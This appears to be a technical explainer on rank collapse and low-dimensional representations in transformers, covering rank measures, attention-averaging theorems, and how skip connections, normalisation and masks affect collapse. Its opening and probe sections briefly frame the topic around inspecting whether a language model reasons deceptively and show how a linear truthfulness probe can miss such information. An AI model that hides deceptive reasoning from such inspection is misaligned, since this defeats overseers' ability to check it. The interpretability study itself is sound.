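# Rank collapse and low-dimensional bottlenecks in deep networks, and what they hide from inspection

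## Rank, representations and the tools that read them

A deep neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces one or more vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that serve as the network's internal representations of the input. These vectors could vary in as many independent directions as they have entries, but they often vary in far fewer. Three forms of this narrowing have names. In rank collapse, the vectors for the different words of a text become more alike in deeper layers. In neural collapse, the vectors for all training images of one class converge on a single point late in training. In anisotropy, vectors crowd into a narrow cone or a few dominant directions. Such narrowing matters to anyone inspecting a network's internals, for instance to learn whether a language model is reasoning deceptively, because the usual tools work on these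 vectors. No tool can recover a distinction that the vectors no longer contain, but better methods may recover one that is weak or awkwardly encoded.

### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

The transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table, and every layer revises these vectors in two stages. First, attention gives each token a weighted average of linearly transformed token vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. In models that generate text, this average includes only the token itself and earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information, and because it averages, it is also the step that can make their vectors alike.

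Neither stage overwrites the vector it works on. A skip connection carries the vector forward, and the stage adds its output to it. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, write one layer as two updates of a token's vector x, with a dial α on the skip connection:

x ← αx + Attention(Norm(x))
x ← αx + FeedForward(Norm(x))

In an ordinary transformer, the skip connection has weight α = 1. When Hofmann and Mäder reduced α to 0.02 in small language models, attention averaged the token vectors at layer after layer, and the vectors converged on a single direction. Many image networks also use skip connections; in the ResNet family, a layer maps x to x + r(x).

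With α = 1, a token's vector at any depth is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel in which each layer takes its input through one linear map and adds its result back through another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. A layer's contribution is therefore the stream after it minus the stream before it, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses this difference to measure how much each layer changes the stream.

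"Norm" in the two updates stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the subtraction removes the vector's component along the direction in which all entries are equal, and the division gives every vector the same length. Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Both versions normalise the input to each block and leave the stream itself unchanged. One token's stream vector can therefore grow far longer than its neighbours' without the attention and feed-forward blocks receiving that difference in length. So a rank computed on the stream can differ a great deal from one computed just after normalisation.

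### The token matrix and the sample matrix

Rank is a property of a matrix, so a claim about rank depends on which vectors form the rows. A token matrix contains the vectors of all the tokens in one input at one layer, with one row per token. A sample matrix covers many inputs and has one row per input, such as the last token's vector or the average over that input's tokens.

Rank collapse concerns the token matrix. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a complete form, in which the rows become exactly proportional to one another and the matrix has rank 1. It also reports a partial form in actual transformers, where many but not all tokens align. Neural collapse concerns the sample matrix. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes,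 and found that the rank across images fell to roughly the number of classes in the deeper layers of their plainer networks.

Neither kind of collapse implies the other. A model could give every token of a text the same vector, but a different vector for each text. All its token matrices would then have rank 1, while its sample matrix might still have full rank. Someone could read off the topic of a text from these vectors, but not which word is the subject of a sentence. A classifier can also give all cat pictures the same average vector while the patches within each picture remain distinct. So token collapse does not imply that the model cannot tell its inputs apart, though many wrong inferences about collapse assume that it does.

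Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, give the two separate names. "Prompt entropy" measures the spread of tokens within one prompt, and "dataset entropy" measures the spread of prompt averages across a dataset. They derive a link between the two only for an idealised model that respects all rotations of its input and is fed Gaussian noise. *Learning to Compress* (2025) looks only at the sample side. It takes one embedding for each of 60,000 texts and finds on the order of 10 effective dimensions after training with one objective and 100 after training with another. Those figures describe variety between documents and don't measure how much the tokens within a document differ. A common hybrid pools the token vectors of many texts into one large matrix. Its rows are tokens, but nearly all of its variety comes from differences between contexts, so it behaves more like a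 sample matrix.

### What "low rank" can mean

Any matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, each corresponding to one of a set of orthogonal directions. The square of a singular value is the sum of the rows' squared coordinates along its direction. Centring the matrix first, by subtracting the average row from every row, makes these directions the principal components and the squared singular values proportional to the variance along each.

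The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. It can't exceed the number of rows, so a ten-token sentence has a token matrix of rank ten at most, however wide the model. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change the exact rank. Rounding error alone can raise a collapsed matrix to full exact rank. The usual fix is to use the numerical rank, which counts only singular values above a cutoff. Researchers must choose both the cutoff and the matrix they apply it to. Masarczyk and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.001 of the largest singular value of the covariance matrix. The singular values of that matrix are proportional to the squares of those of the centred data, so the cutoff is equivalent to about 0.03 of the centred data's largest singular value.

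Stable rank needs no cutoff. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it always lies between 1 and the exact rank. Its weakness is that the largest singular value dominates it. Ipsen and Saibaba give an example in which each of n singular values is half the previous one, so the exact rank is n but the stable rank stays below 4/3. They also show that deleting a row can raise the stable rank, which never happens with exact rank. Suppose the rows of a matrix are the vectors of 101 tokens, all mutually perpendicular, 100 of length 1 and one of length 100. The stable rank is 1.01, and deleting the long row raises it to 100.

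Effective rank uses all the singular values of a matrix. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposes dividing each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ, then taking the exponential of the entropy of those shares, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). For k equal singular values the result is k, and unequal values can give a non-integer. Del Giudice (2020) describes such indices as the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance.

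A second version computes the shares from the squared singular values, pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², and both versions are called "effective rank". *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) computes it from the singular values of the hidden states, while *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) uses the covariance matrix, and therefore squared singular values. Both papers follow Roy and Vetterli's formula exactly but apply it to different matrices. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors also call the stable rank "effective rank" or "numerical rank".

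Applied researchers commonly count how many principal components it takes to reach some share of the total variance, often 95 or 99 per cent.

A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 shows how much these measures differ. The squared singular values are 100, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 103. The component counts apply if the matrix is already centred.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
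| Exact rank | values above zero | 4 |
| Numerical rank, cutoff at 1% of the largest | values above 0.1 | 4 |
| Numerical rank, cutoff at 20% of the largest | values above 2 | 1 |
| Stable rank | 103 / 100 | 1.03 |
| Effective rank, singular values | shares 10/13, 1/13, 1/13, 1/13; entropy 0.79 | 2.21 |
| Effective rank, squared values | shares 100/103, 1/103, 1/103, 1/103; entropy 0.16 | 1.18 |
| Components for 95% of variance | the first carries 97.1% | 1 |
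| Components for 99% of variance | three carry 99.03% | 3 |

Squaring shifts weight towards the largest value, so the squared version is never larger than the unsquared one. Skean and colleagues state the reverse inequality as a theorem in the February 2025 version of their paper, but this spectrum is a counterexample. Their proof scales the singular values and their squares so that each set sums to 1, but it still treats the second set as the squares of the first, which is possible only for a matrix of rank 1.

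Centring can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the 10 comes entirely from an average vector that all rows share. Subtracting the average row then leaves 1, 1 and 1, and every measure in the table gives 3.

Published numbers differ in the same way. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the residual stream in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, has an effective rank of around 90 per cent of its dimensions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the closely related Llama 3 8B the entropy of the middle layers drops to about 0.02, where a matrix of rank 1 would give zero. Wang and colleagues pooled 10 million token vectors, centred them, discarded those of extreme length and used unsquared singular values. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues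 took the token matrix of one prompt at a time, uncentred, with squared values, and kept the first token, whose vector is far longer than the rest. The two results don't contradict each other, because a finding of "low rank" depends on the matrix, the centring and the measure.

### Probes and attributions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the representations of a frozen network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. For a hidden vector h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts only W and b. The label can be any property, such as the class of an image, the sentiment of a sentence or the truth of a statement. High accuracy on new examples shows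 that flat boundaries in the space of representations separate the labels.

A linear probe's accuracy depends on how a representation encodes information as well as on what information it contains. Alain and Bengio trained probes throughout ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the error fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent after the last block. The later layers can't have added information about the image, because by the data processing inequality, anything computed from a representation contains at most as much information about the input as the representation did. They had rearranged the existing information so that a linear map could extract it. A probe's success also doesn't establish that the network uses the property to produce its output, which matters when the property is deception.

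An attribution is a score for how much an input or internal component contributed to a particular output. Ferrando and colleagues survey the main methods. One takes the gradient of the output with respect to a token's vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that vector, and often multiplies the gradient by the vector itself. Another deletes the token and measures the change in the output's probability. A shortcut for internal components relies on the residual stream being a sum. The final score of a candidate next word splits into one term per attention head and feed-forward block, and each term is that component's attribution. A probe tests whether information is present at some point in the network, whereas an attribution is meant to show what an output depended on. Different methods can give different attributions for the same output.

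### Erased, faint, misread

When a probe or an attribution comes back empty, there are three possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

A layer may erase information. If it represents a sentence by the sum of its word vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" yield the same vector, and no tool can recover the word order from it. But erasure is always local to a particular representation. The separate word vectors still exist one layer earlier, and a skip connection might carry them past the sum.

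The information may be faint, meaning recoverable but carried by little variance. If the second direction in the spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 records whether a sentence is in the past tense, it holds 1/103 of the variance, or just under 1 per cent. An analyst who keeps only enough principal components to cover 95 per cent of the variance discards the tense, while a probe on the full vectors can still read it as long as the noise in that direction is smaller still. The stable rank is 1.03 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

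The tool may also misread information that is clearly present in the representation. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when a claim is true and −1 when it is false, and a second is +1 when the model asserts the claim and −1 when it denies it. Both vary widely, and their product is +1 when the model spoke truthfully and −1 when it did not. The truthful cases occupy two opposite corners of a square and the untruthful cases occupy the other two. No straight line puts more than three of the four corners on the correct side, so a linear probe for truthfulness fails.

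## Why repeated attention makes tokens alike

### Averaging shrinks differences

An attention layer averages vectors using positive weights that sum to 1, so the result always lies between those vectors. Suppose two tokens are represented by the numbers 0 and 1, and each gives weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. The first becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the second becomes 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2. A second layer with the same weights shrinks it to 0.04 and a third to 0.008, while the mean stays at 0.5.

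Each layer in this example multiplies the gap by the same factor, 0.2. In real attention the gap can shrink faster, because the weights are computed from the tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function turns a token's scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values. As tokens become alike, their keys do too, so each token's scores move closer together. In the example, the weights would drift from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.5 and 0.5, and a layer with weights of exactly 0.5 would close the gap completely.

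### The theorem for attention alone

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a bound for networks built only from attention layers, without skip connections or feed-forward blocks. They measure how far a token matrix X is from having identical rows. The residual is

res(X) = X − 1xᵀ

where 1xᵀ is a matrix with the same vector x in every row, and x is the choice that makes the residual smallest. Under ordinary squared distance, x is the mean token, and the residual contains each token's deviation from that mean. The theorem uses a different measure of size. It takes the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values, and then the square root of their product. If r is the size of the residual at the input and r_L its size after L layers, then

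r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r^(3^L), with c = 4βH/√d

Here H is the number of heads per layer, and β is an upper limit on the combined size of a head's weight matrices.

For one layer the bound reduces to c·r³. The cube can be explained by writing each token as the shared vector x plus its own deviation, which splits the scores into several terms. Some are the same for every token that a given token can attend to, and these have no effect because adding a constant to all scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Another term depends only on the token that receives attention. If only this term remained, all tokens would use identical weights and immediately become identical. The last term multiplies one token's deviation by another's, so it is quadratic in r. Only this term makes the tokens' averages differ, and because those averages are taken over deviations, they contribute the third factor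 of r.

Repeating the step raises r to the powers 3, 9, 27 and so on. The exponent grows exponentially with depth, which is why the term is "doubly exponential". With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007.

The bound falls only if c·r² is below 1. With c = 1 and r = 2, it rises to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't guarantee that the residual shrinks. Dong and colleagues give the condition for several heads as c < 1, but that isn't enough when the residual is large. For example, the bound also grows with c = 0.5 and r = 2. The proof also covers only tokens whose scores already differ little, because one step replaces eᶻ with 1 + 2z, which is an upper bound only for z between 0 and about 1.26.

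In practice, collapse also occurs where the bound does not guarantee it. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. In all three, both before and after training, the residual dropped rapidly relative to the size of the whole token matrix. The researchers caution that removing skip connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward blocks inputs unlike any they were trained on. In a smaller test, they trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without skip connections or a feed-forward block, the two paths converged. This effect was weaker in wider layers and hardly visible at 128 dimensions, as the theorem suggests, since wider layers began with a larger β.

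Extra heads don't prevent the collapse. The network's output is a sum over paths that each pass through one head per layer. With H heads in each of L layers, the number of paths, H^L, grows exponentially with depth, but each path's residual shrinks doubly exponentially. Feed-forward blocks can slow the process by stretching differences between tokens. The argument doesn't hold for networks with skip connections, which add paths that bypass layers.

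### Oversmoothing and low-pass filtering

Researchers on graph neural networks had met the same problem earlier. These networks process linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule, and each layer updates an item's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes oversmoothing as the convergence of these vectors to a common one through repeated mixing. A common measure is the Dirichlet energy,

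E = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where N is the number of items, hᵢ is the vector of item i, and j runs over its neighbours. For the two tokens above, E is the squared gap: 1, then 0.04, then 0.0016.

An attention layer without a mask is a graph network in which every token is a neighbour of every other, with learned weights on the links. Lee points to a proof that graph networks with attention still lose expressive power exponentially, though some researchers had hoped that learned weights would let a network avoid oversmoothing by ignoring neighbours whose information it did not need. One reason for the loss is that the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some mixing always remains. Designers of graph networks mostly avoid the problem by rarely using more than six layers. Oversmoothing differs from over-squashing, in which a fixed-size vector has to hold information from too many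 distant items. Over-squashing depends on the graph's shape and can occur even when the vectors remain very different.

A third account borrows from signal processing. If the tokens of an input form a signal, their mean is its zero-frequency component and the deviations from the mean contain all the higher frequencies. Averaging preserves the first and weakens the rest, which is what a low-pass filter does. Lee, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer*, express this as

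‖deviations after attention‖ ≤ λ · ‖deviations before‖

The inequality guarantees shrinkage only when λ is below 1, and in the two-token example λ is 0.2. It uses a fixed factor per layer, whereas Dong's bound also accounts for how the weights even out as tokens converge.

Lee and colleagues found that the high-frequency part declined with depth in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The decline was slower in early layers, where patches attend mostly to their immediate neighbours. They then added random noise to either the quarter of tokens that contributed most to the high frequencies or the quarter that contributed least. Noise in the first group hurt classification more, so the classifier relied on the component that attention weakens.

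### One vector, one direction or several clusters

All these accounts describe tokens becoming more alike, but they define the end point differently. Three small token matrices illustrate the differences.

| Token vectors | Exact rank | Residual | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), (1,2), (1,2), (1,2) | 1 | zero | one vector |
| (1,2), (2,4), (3,6), (−1,−2) | 1 | above zero | one direction |
| (1,0), (1,0), (0,1), (0,1) | 2 | above zero | two clusters |

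Dong's theorem and the usual definition of oversmoothing concern the first row. Rank collapse in the broader sense also includes the second row, where tokens can still differ in length and sign. Dirichlet energy can be misleading because halving every vector at each layer drives it to zero without changing the rank. It can also be zero when a graph has two unconnected parts and the vectors are identical within each part but differ between them.

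The third row is the subject of a separate line of theory. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat tokens as particles and depth as time. Each token moves continuously in the direction of its attention output, which amounts to having a skip connection at every layer, and the weights stay the same throughout. Without normalisation the vectors can grow exponentially, so the theorems describe positions after dividing out that growth. The outcome depends on the value matrix V:

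- If V is the identity matrix, almost all starting positions lead tokens to the corners of a polytope, a many-sided solid. The corners are usually far fewer than the tokens.
- If V has a single, positive leading eigenvalue (and the queries and keys meet a further condition), tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. This fixes only one coordinate, so they may still differ in every other.
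- If V is minus the identity, all tokens converge on zero.

Geshkovski and colleagues contrast this variety with the single tight cluster that Dong found without skip connections.

Keeping every vector at length 1, an idealised form of layer normalisation, changes the long-run result. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) shows that tokens converge to one cluster under a range of conditions. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) gives a general version in which the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement converges to a single point, however sharply attention favours similar tokens. This happens even though the model includes a skip connection.

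Tokens can take extremely long to merge into a single cluster, however. Let s be the sharpness of attention, the number that multiplies the similarities before the softmax. If the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group tightens within a time proportional to s. The groups then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with s, before merging one after another. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) treats this long intermediate stage as desirable, since the model loses expressive power when only one cluster remains. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) finds similar long-lived clusters when tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Rigollet compares the process to mean-shift, a clustering algorithm that moves each data point towards a nearby region of high density. In the cases mathematicians have worked out, the number of temporary clusters grows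 roughly with the square root of s.

A network has finitely many layers, so this intermediate stage may matter more than the final one. At this stage, tokens in different clusters remain distinguishable, and only differences within a cluster disappear. Constant weights are a strong assumption, although ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer. Rigollet reproduces measurements from a pretrained ALBERT in which the similarity between pairs of tokens moves towards 1 with depth.

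### Why the query and key weights stop learning

Collapse also interferes with training. Query and key matrices affect the output only by changing the attention weights. Suppose a token's output is w·a + (1 − w)·b, where a and b are the values of two tokens. Its derivative with respect to w is a − b. If the tokens are identical, this is zero, and changing the weights does not change the output. The gradient, which training uses to adjust each parameter, is therefore zero for the query and key matrices.

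Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated this for networks with random initial weights. They assumed that each token attends equally to all others, which becomes exact as the query and key vectors grow infinitely long and is a good approximation at ordinary lengths of about 512. The expected squared gradient for the query matrix contains the factor

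‖XᵀX − n·x̄x̄ᵀ‖²

where n is the number of tokens and x̄ is the mean token. The expression inside is n times the covariance matrix of the tokens, and it is zero when all rows of X are equal. The gradient for the value matrix depends on the mean token instead, so it can survive. Noci and colleagues remark that the covariance is zero for any matrix of rank 1, but that isn't so. Two tokens x and 2x share one direction and still have a nonzero covariance. Their theorem itself correctly requires identical rows.

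Training might still escape collapse if the first layer's tokens remain distinct, because that layer receives a usable gradient and could restore differences between tokens in later layers. Noci and colleagues tested this on German–English translation and found that escape was harder in deeper networks, whose tokens were more closely aligned from the start. Because these results concern the start of training, they show why a network that begins in collapse may never become useful, but not how alike the tokens are in a network that trained successfully.

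### Collapse with longer contexts

Tokens can also become alike within a single layer if there are many of them. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) call this rank collapse in width, where width is the number of tokens, T. They studied an attention layer with random weights and mutually perpendicular input tokens. Its attention matrix, which has one row of weights per token, splits into a uniform part, with 1/T in every entry, and a random remainder. The uniform part gives every token the same average of all the tokens, and it has a singular value of 1 for any T. The largest singular value of the remainder is about 2σ/√T, where σ depends on the initial query and key weights. If σ = 1, this value is about 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 10,000.

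The stable rank of XXᵀ, where X is the layer's output, provably tends to 1 as T grows. This result depends on using XXᵀ rather than X, because the singular values of XXᵀ are the squares of those of X. Each of the T − 1 smaller singular values of X is roughly 1/√T of the largest. Relative to the largest, their squares add up to a constant, so the stable rank of X stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Their fourth powers add up to only about 1/T, so the stable rank of XXᵀ falls to 1. Every direction but one therefore becomes individually weak, but together these directions still hold a fixed share of the sum of squared singular values of X.

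Nait Saada and colleagues also measured untrained BERT-family models on ordinary sentences and found that the stable rank fell quickly as the text grew longer. When they subtracted 1/T from every attention weight, the stable rank grew in proportion to T instead. The subtraction slowed collapse with depth but did not stop it. The rank fell with depth even when they replaced the attention matrix with the identity, so that tokens did not mix. Multiplying many random value matrices stretches all vectors along one direction, which produces the second row of the table above without any averaging.

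Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, examine how text length affects attention in a simplified layer where every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ. With a scaling factor s, a token's attention weight is proportional to eˢ on itself and to e^(ρs) on each other token. Suppose s = 5 and ρ = 0.5. In a text of 10 tokens, 57 per cent of each token's attention goes to itself. In a text of 1,000, only about 1 per cent does, so each token's output is close to the average over all tokens.

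The remedy in this model is to increase sharpness with the number of tokens n, as s = γ log n. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), a single layer without a skip connection brings all tokens to one direction as n grows. Above that threshold, each token attends only to itself, and the layer does nothing. With ρ = 0.5 the threshold is 2, and at γ = 2 the cosine rises to 0.8. Chen and colleagues note that Qwen, a family of language models, already scales its attention scores by log n.

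The amount of sharpening that prevents collapse depends on how similarities between tokens are distributed, so other models of the tokens give other critical rates. If the scores behave like random Gaussian numbers, a rate of √(log n) is enough, because the largest of n such numbers stands out. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) considers random tokens in a space of fixed dimension D and finds a rate of n^(2/(D−1)). As n grows, more tokens lie close to any given query, so attention must become much sharper to tell them apart.

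### Attention that is too sharp

Making attention sharper can cause the opposite failure. In attention entropy collapse, each token puts nearly all its weight on a few others, and training becomes unstable. "Entropy" here measures the spread of one token's attention weights, unlike the entropy of singular values used to compute effective rank. One can rise while the other falls. For example, perfectly even attention has the highest possible entropy but gives every token the same output.

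Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, place both failures on one scale. They draw the initial weights so that attention scores have a standard deviation of g·√(log T), and let T grow without limit. For normalised tokens with average cosine ρ, the behaviour changes at

g = √(2/(1 − ρ))

Below this value, attention is nearly uniform and one layer brings the cosine similarity between tokens to 1. Above it, tokens stay distinct, but each attends to only a few others, which depend on the random initial weights.

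That distinctness holds only for one layer at a time. The threshold rises as tokens become alike, from 1.4 at ρ = 0 to 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 4.5 at ρ = 0.9. With g = 4 and a starting cosine of 0.5, applying their formula repeatedly gives cosines of 0.67, 0.84, 0.98 and then 1. A stack of attention layers can therefore begin with overly sharp attention and still end in rank collapse.

Giorlandino and Goldt find that sufficiently strong skip connections can counter the first failure but not the second, so they recommend starting below the threshold. Below it, however, the query and key gradients vanish for very long inputs even when the tokens are distinct. They explain that the skip connections still carry a gradient to the token embeddings, and that the first update then breaks the symmetric arrangement the calculation depends on. In their experiments with a 60-layer BERT on short children's stories,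 models that started in either kind of collapse failed to train.

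## Whether trained transformers suffer rank collapse

Transformers in everyday use trained successfully, so something must keep their token representations distinct. The collapse theorem covers attention alone, but a real transformer also has skip connections, feed-forward blocks, layer normalisation and usually a mask. Each of these can change the outcome, though researchers disagree about how, especially for layer normalisation.

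### Skip connections

A skip connection carries each token's old value past the averaging, but the differences between tokens can still shrink relative to what the tokens share, depending on the value weights. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) analyses a network that repeats one layer with fixed attention and weights. In the previous section's example, the two tokens have values 0 and 1, and each puts an attention weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. If each layer adds h times this weighted average to a token's old value, where h stands in for the value and output matrices, it multiplies the mean by 1 + h and the gap by 1 + 0.2h. With h = 1, the mean doubles while the gap grows by only a fifth, so the tokens become more alike relative to their size. With h = −0.5, the mean halves while the gap shrinks by only a tenth,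 so they become less alike.

For full matrices, h is replaced by the eigenvalues of the combined value and output matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. With the skip connection, the tokens converge if the eigenvalues are all positive, but the differences between tokens outlast their mean if the eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 0. Without the skip connection, the tokens converge in either case. Even with it, the token matrix usually approaches rank 1 as depth goes to infinity, so the tokens share a direction but differ in length and sign.

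Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, makes the stronger claim that adding the attention output raises the exact rank of almost every low-rank token matrix. As stated, the theorem is vacuous, because low-rank matrices already have measure zero among all matrices. It has content only if "almost every" refers to matrices of one given rank, where the claim is plausible. Even then, identical tokens are an important exception. Every weighted average of them is the same vector, so attention with a skip connection can't make them different again.

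The strength of the skip connection relative to the blocks also matters. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) adds an adjustable skip strength that gives a guarantee against collapse. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) observed collapse early in training a 12-layer language model at a high learning rate. Their model normalised after each addition, which rescales the skip path too. Shrinking each block's output to as little as 1/24 of its size reversed the collapse before the model diverged.

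### Feed-forward blocks

The nonlinearity in a feed-forward block can raise the rank. Take the tokens (1,2), (2,4), (3,6) and (−1,−2), which all lie on one line through the origin and so form a matrix of rank 1. Subtracting 2 from every entry and setting negative results to zero gives (0,0), (0,2), (1,4) and (0,0), a matrix of rank 2. The rank has risen even though the first and last tokens have become identical. A feed-forward block can't separate identical tokens, since equal inputs give equal outputs.

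*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that feed-forward blocks lower the correlation between tokens in untrained networks. In all the standard trained ImageNet classifiers that Dovonon and colleagues measured, however, both the feed-forward blocks and attention lowered the effective rank (computed from unsquared singular values).

Cirrincione considers feed-forward blocks sufficient but not necessary for preventing collapse. He argues that their real function is to create directions outside the span of the original tokens, which he says no stack of attention layers could do. But his proof about skip connections relies on attention creating such directions through its value matrices. A safer claim is that feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to each token separately, which attention does not do.

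### The dispute over layer normalisation

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in preventing collapse, because the value matrix could absorb its rescaling. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) point out that the value matrix cannot do this, because it applies the same transformation to every token while normalisation divides each token by its own norm.

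They also construct a case in which the rescaling prevents collapse. In one version, the first token is at (0, 1) and the second is at (−0.5, −0.87). The second token attends equally to both, and their average is (−0.25, 0.07). The value matrix adds twice the first coordinate to the second, which gives (−0.25, −0.43), exactly half the second token's old vector. Normalisation restores its length, and the next layer repeats the cycle. Without normalisation, the second token would get shorter while the first did not, so the first would dominate the average and both would end at (0, 1).

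Wu and colleagues prove that with suitable weights, attention with normalisation has equilibria of every rank from one to full. But if the value matrices only rotate or reflect, tokens still converge exponentially to one point under broad conditions. In simulations, relatively few starting positions led to the higher-rank equilibria. So normalisation can prevent collapse, but the proof doesn't show that trained models rely on this mechanism.

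Cirrincione instead examines a single application of layer normalisation. He claims that, under mild conditions, it leaves the affine rank (the number of independent directions in which tokens differ) exactly unchanged. This is slightly too strong. The tokens (1,−1,0), (2,0,−2) and (3,1,−4) meet his conditions and lie on a straight line, so their affine rank is 1. Normalisation gives them equal lengths but keeps them distinct, and three distinct points on a sphere never lie on one line, so the affine rank becomes 2. Under his conditions the affine rank can change by at most one, so his main point still holds.

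These results are compatible. A single normalisation barely affects the exact rank, but it resets the tokens' lengths, which changes what the next layer does. Over many layers, these changes can determine where the tokens end up. A single normalisation can also immediately change the effective or stable rank. In the earlier example of 101 perpendicular tokens, one of them 100 times longer than the rest, dividing each token by its length raises the stable rank from 1.01 to 101, while the exact rank stays at 101. Layer normalisation raised the effective rank in every trained model that Dovonon and colleagues tested.

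### Masks and learned attention patterns

In attention without normalisation, a mask does not prevent collapse as long as one token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Under the causal mask of text-generating models, the first token has this position. Wu and colleagues prove that differences then shrink by at least a factor of

(1 − εʳ)^(1/r)

per layer on average, where ε is a lower limit on the permitted attention weights and r is the number of layers that influence needs to reach every token. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 for r = 1 and about 0.999998 for r = 5.

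This guarantees a minimum speed of collapse, so it is consistent with slower collapse under local masks but doesn't prove it. In experiments on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts, attention-only versions of BERT collapsed under all four masks tested, but did so more slowly when tokens could attend only to their neighbours. In randomly initialised versions, adding normalisation alone kept the residual well above zero.

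Trained models also learn attention patterns that mix tokens very little. In an attention sink, tokens put most of their attention on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a diagonal pattern, tokens attend mainly to themselves. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) found that 0.6 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5 per cent in Gemma 7B put at least 40 per cent of their attention on the diagonal. Sinks are more common, which they explain by proving, for simplified tasks, that a sink often needs smaller weights than a diagonal pattern, and training favours smaller weights.

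They then compared the average cosine similarity between tokens before and after attention in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. The value and output weights lowered the similarity, and the attention weights raised it by slightly more. When they replaced the learned attention with uniform attention, the similarity rose far more. In principle, the skip connection and value weights could offset even uniform attention, but few heads met the condition for this. The comparison scales each head's output up to the size of the residual stream, so it shows the effect of the attention pattern rather than the actual change in each layer.

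### Token similarity in trained models

Token representations in trained language models often become more alike with depth without collapsing to rank 1. Wu and colleagues measured BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on the same excerpts. Cosine similarities between tokens rose, but the token matrices kept full rank, with their smallest singular values well above zero. In more recent models, *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that effective rank falls or stays low in the deeper layers of Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B. Models trained further to both retrieve documents and generate text generally had an even lower effective rank.

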